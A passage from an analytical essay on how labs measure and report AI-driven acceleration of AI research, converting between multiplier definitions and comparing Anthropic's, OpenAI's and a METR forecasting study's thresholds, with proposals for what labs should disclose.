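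By dprkay's estimate, the Opus models have been improving by about 35 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. That difference can't continue for long unless the smaller Opus models overtake the larger Mythos ones. Opus may be improving faster partly because Anthropic can now distil Mythos into it, dprkay suggests, though this doesn't fully account for Opus 5.5, which is already close to the Mythos trend line. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the unaided lab use distillation too, so gains from distillation raise the index without raising the progress multiplier.

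It also takes time for a model's help to show up in its successors. Researchers have to learn to use the model, and their improvements then have to go through a training run. According to dprkay, improvements to pretraining, the first stage of training, take perhaps three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later stages. dprkay thinks Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. If so, an average over the year would be too high for the models in use at the start and too low for those in use at the end.

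This delay weakens the agreement between Cotra's 10-fold estimate and the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The staff were rating the most capable internal model in October 2026, whereas the progress METR measured came from research done over the previous year, mostly with weaker models. If the October model makes people 12 times as productive, most of the effect will appear in models that METR hasn't yet seen.

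Outsiders face a further difficulty because they usually know only when a model was released, whereas METR learned when each one became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Suppose staff get two models six months apart and the second scores 15 points higher, a pace of 30 points a year. If the company releases the first at once but holds the second back for three months, the release dates are nine months apart and imply a pace of only 20 points a year.

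## What must be stated before two multipliers can be compared?

Suppose Lab A reports a multiplier of 3 and Lab B reports a multiplier of 2. Lab A means serial labour acceleration: without AI, its staff would have to work three times as fast to get as much done. Lab B means that its overall AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Greenblatt's constants (a labour exponent of 0.55, with algorithms supplying two thirds of progress) put both labs on the same scales:

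| | Serial labour acceleration | Progress multiplier | Speed-up in overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 3 | 1.8 | 1.55 |
| Lab B | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Lab B reports the smaller number but has the larger speed-up. This ranking doesn't depend much on the constants. Lab A would have the larger speed-up only if the labour exponent were above 0.83, and the highest value Greenblatt finds plausible is 0.7.

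The ranking depends much more on what Lab B is comparing its progress with. Suppose Lab B means that its progress is twice as fast as last year. If hiring and new ideas would have made progress 1.5 times as fast without AI, then AI accounts for a factor of only 1.33, and Lab A is ahead.

### Eight things to state

A lab can prevent mistakes like these by publishing eight pieces of information with its multiplier:

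| Information | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The quantity that has sped up | Readers take faster coding or faster researchers for faster progress. |
| The model and the software around it | A model gets the credit for a better harness, or a public model gets the credit for an unreleased one. |
| The number of copies and their speed | A lab that has bought more inference chips seems to have a better model. |
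| The experiment compute, and whether the comparison holds it fixed | Progress from extra chips counts as help from AI. |
| The staff, and how the lab has integrated the model | A model seems weak because a lab is slow to approve its work, or seems to improve when a lab dismisses people. |
| The research agenda | A lab whose experiments are cheap and easy to check seems to have better AI than a lab whose experiments are slow. |
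| The baseline and the dates | Hiring, or an unusually slow earlier year, makes AI look more helpful than it is. |
| The range of uncertainty | Readers rank labs whose figures are too imprecise to rank. |

Lab B could state all of this in a short paragraph. It might write that from April to September its algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast (probably 1.8 to 3.3) as they would have with the same experiment chips and no AI newer than the coding assistants of 2024. It could add that 1,500 staff used its newest internal model through its own agent software, and that the model could start small experiments without approval. It could also report that an average of 40,000 copies ran at 100 tokens per second, and that 60% of the research effort went into making models cheaper to run.

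Readers who know which quantity a lab measured can convert it, as in the first table. An unstated baseline is harder to fill in, because only people inside the lab know how many people it hired and how many chips it added.

The ranges two labs give for their multipliers can overlap even when one lab is clearly ahead, if both ranges depend on the same assumption. METR's estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. If a rival's estimate rose and fell with the same choices, one lab might be ahead under all of them. Labs should therefore say where their uncertainty comes from as well as how large it is.

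### A standard lab, a real lab or a curve

Researchers can shorten the list by calculating every multiplier for the same imaginary lab, with agreed staff, chips and working habits. Kokotajlo and Lifland do part of this by using OpenBrain's staff and compute for every company, though they acknowledge that the result may not describe any real lab.

The choice of reference conditions can also decide which model looks better. Suppose one model can do half of all research tasks, while another can do nine tenths but needs ten times as much compute to run. Suppose also that a lab has enough chips for the first model to supply ten times as much labour as the human staff. On the same chips, the second model would supply only as much labour as the staff. The formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implies that the first model would raise research capacity 4.3-fold and the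 second 2-fold. With ten times as many inference chips, the first would raise it 5.5-fold and the second 11-fold.

Reference conditions give each model one number, but that number still applies only to a particular kind of lab. Forecasters could reduce this problem by agreeing on two or three reference labs, for example one with few chips and one with many, and publishing each model's multiplier at each lab.

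A figure for a real lab avoids these hypothetical choices. Someone who wants to know how soon Anthropic will have much more capable models should count Anthropic's own chips, staff and habits, because they all affect the answer. But another lab can't use that figure to estimate what it would gain from the same model. It is also a poor guide to the same lab's future if the lab is about to double its chips.

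A third option is to publish how the multiplier responds to each input, as a curve or a set of elasticities. Suppose Lab B reports a serial labour acceleration of 5.3 and a labour exponent of 0.55. A rival that expects only half the acceleration, because its staff use AI less, can calculate a progress multiplier of about 1.7 for itself, compared with Lab B's 2.5.

An elasticity can help show how close a lab is to the point where AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or training compute, which a multiplier alone cannot show. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive. They calculate that the gain per point would have to reach 15% for progress to keep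 accelerating without those added resources.

However, the 9% comes from engineers' reported uplift, so any vagueness in what they meant also makes the elasticity vague. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. An elasticity describes the response to a small change under present conditions, and it can be badly wrong for a large one. Under a CES function with $\rho = -0.5$ and equal weights, progress has an elasticity of 0.5 to labour before AI arrives. The first tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2.3 and the second by only 1.4, whereas a constant elasticity of 0.5 would give 3.2 each time.

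Labs rarely publish enough data for a response curve. If they did, anyone could calculate a multiplier for any reference lab they chose.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Missing conditions have practical consequences when a company uses a multiplier to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

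Dramatic acceleration requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" its models' aggregate capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It also requires that automation of research or engineering plausibly be a substantial cause, rather than more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow about 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally would in two. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not be the same as doubling the rate of progress.

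In Anthropic's example, if training compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year. If AI is the only cause, the progress multiplier would then be 3. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a serial labour acceleration of about 7.4. The same scenario can therefore be described as a doubling of overall progress, a tripling of algorithmic progress or a roughly sevenfold speed-up of researchers.

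The policy covers the quantity and the baseline well. Progress must be double each of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.

The policy is vaguer about cause, because it sets no minimum for "substantially attributable". METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli, who counted the extra experiment chips separately, attributed 44% to it. Both figures might count as substantial, but if a company required more than half, only METR's would qualify. The policy also doesn't hold experiment compute fixed, as the definition of the progress multiplier does, so the disagreement over how much to attribute to AI remains even if everyone accepts the same measurements.

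### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to explain how it complies with new laws, and there it called the framework the foundation of its approach.

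One sign of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is that generational improvements in models arrive five times as fast as normal for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not define "generational improvement" or "several months" and gives no way to judge whether two releases represent equal progress. At five times the normal pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress and nine months would bring 45. The paper predicts that about three years' worth will accumulate before the threshold takes effect, which would take roughly seven months at that pace.

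The critique proposes that OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon, devised by METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Outsiders could check this more easily than a speed-up inside OpenAI. But the time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, so two companies whose models had the same time horizon could still be progressing at very different speeds.

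### Threefold acceleration in a forecasting study

Soon after GPT-5 was released, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was. The formal question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

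To compare an old model with a newer, better one, forecasters had to estimate how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match it. They were to assume that developers had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether the two models were equally good, based largely on their economic value, because no single benchmark covers such different models.

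This definition specifies several conditions that other thresholds leave open. It covers overall progress, from both compute and algorithms, and fixes the baseline period and the length of the acceleration. The pace doesn't have to be steady, so one year at five times the old pace and one at the old pace would count. AI doesn't have to be the cause either, so a sudden enough increase in chip production would qualify, although both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely.

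METR's introduction, however, describes a threefold acceleration as fitting the three years of progress up to GPT-5 into every year. Epoch AI found that the best benchmark scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, partway through those three years. If the slower pace had held since 2018, and if benchmark scores track effective compute, progress over the three years averaged about 1.4 times the 2018–2024 pace. Tripling that average would give about 4.2 times the older pace.

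The median expert gave threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR found signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. The percentages are only suggestive because there were so few participants and they interpreted the concepts so differently.

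Greenblatt's constants show how far apart the three thresholds are if AI is the only cause of the acceleration and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate:

| Threshold | Speed-up in overall AI progress | Progress multiplier | Serial labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| METR's forecasting study | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 7 | 34 |

The serial labour acceleration of 34 in OpenAI's row is based on reading generational improvement as overall progress, and it is slightly outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts his formula. If OpenAI meant algorithmic progress alone, the figure would be about 19. The baselines also differ. By an earlier calculation, Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was about twice the pace of 2024–2025 but could have been 3.6 times the pace of 2022–2024. A company could therefore be near a twofold threshold measured from one baseline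 and past a threefold threshold measured from another.

### When does 1.97 count as 2?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how such details affect a real decision. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

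METR's broader criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A survey about whether AI can replace people can't detect this acceleration. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research automation before its next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026).

By then the question was whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 2. At METR's figure of 1.97, a year's work falls about eleven days short of two years' normal progress, a difference far too small to measure. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations,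 leaned towards thinking it had not.

The choice of baseline could change the result by much more than eleven days. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused its speed-up in 2025, though it thought AI had helped to sustain the faster pace. If other factors caused it, the 2025 pace may be the right baseline, because it is the fastest Anthropic has achieved without much help from AI. Suppose progress became 1.3 times as fast in 2025 for other reasons, and AI then raised it to 2.1 times the 2024 pace. Anthropic would have doubled its 2024 pace but would be only 1.6 times as fast as in 2025.

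A similar difference arose in November, when Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She summarised the test as a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR's central estimate of 1.9 nearly meets that test. But Anthropic's policy also requires a doubling of the rate it would expect without AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, progress was only about 1.6 times the rate without AI.

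On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

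It is reasonable to let forecasts count, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is complete, and a company that waits for them may strengthen its safeguards too late. But a forecast needs the same supporting details as a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. Readers therefore know that Anthropic expects a doubling but can't compare its forecast with another company's.

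### What researchers want labs to publish

Two groups have proposed data that would fill many of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues chose measures that they think labs could feasibly make public. Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and suggest who should collect each. Several of the proposals correspond to conditions in the list above:

| Condition | Proposed data |
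|---|---|
| Quantity | How fast the lab's algorithms are becoming more efficient (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| Copies and experiment compute | How R&D spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers (Cunningham and colleagues); how the lab uses its compute (Chan and colleagues) |
| Staff and integration | Numbers of researchers, how they spend their time, and what AI systems have permission to do (Chan and colleagues) |
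| How much is due to AI | The share of technical advances that AI produced (Cunningham and colleagues); staff surveys and randomised comparisons of people and AI (Chan and colleagues) |

Chan and colleagues think companies can fairly easily track headcount, how compute is used and the split of spending between capital and labour. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more work, and randomised trials take much more. They warn that no single metric follows automation perfectly and recommend using several together. For instance, one can infer little about speed from the share of advances that AI produced unless one also knows how many advances the lab would have made without AI.

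Spending figures could also help narrow down the exponents that many conversions depend on. If a lab divides its research budget as efficiently as possible and its production function is Cobb-Douglas, it spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Greenblatt's labour exponent has to be adjusted first, because money buys extra people rather than faster ones. If doubling the staff helps as much as making everyone 1.5 times faster, his constants imply that about 42% of what a lab spends on staff and experiments combined should go to staff. If a lab spent far less than that on staff, that would be evidence for a lower labour exponent, a lower value for extra people, or an inefficient budget.

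The main objection to publishing such data is that it could help rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. This is also a safety argument, because revealing which uses of AI had accelerated Anthropic's research most might speed up the whole industry.

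Some data carries little risk of this kind. If a rival learns that experiment compute grew two- to threefold in a year, it still doesn't know which experiments worked. For more sensitive data, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would help a government follow the overall pace, but they can't be used to compare two labs. They also may not protect secrets well, because if only three labs reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined figure for the other two.

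Outside reviewers can examine a company's secrets and publish only a judgement. METR could state its main conclusions about Anthropic and indicate which important evidence it had to leave out. That is much better than an unchecked claim, but METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The same reviewer would also have to examine several labs by the same method before anyone could compare them. Mowshowitz favours stronger measures and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

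Outsiders can also do some of the work without the labs' help. Chan and colleagues suggest that research organisations estimate headcounts and uses of compute from public sources, and design standard surveys and time-tracking software. If every lab asked its staff the same question, answers of 4 from two different companies would at least mean roughly the same thing.

Confidentiality doesn't explain every omission. A lab can say whether its multiplier refers to researchers, algorithms or overall progress, which period it is comparing with, and whether it has counted extra chips, without revealing how it does its research. Anthropic could have written "roughly two" in August without disclosing its methods.
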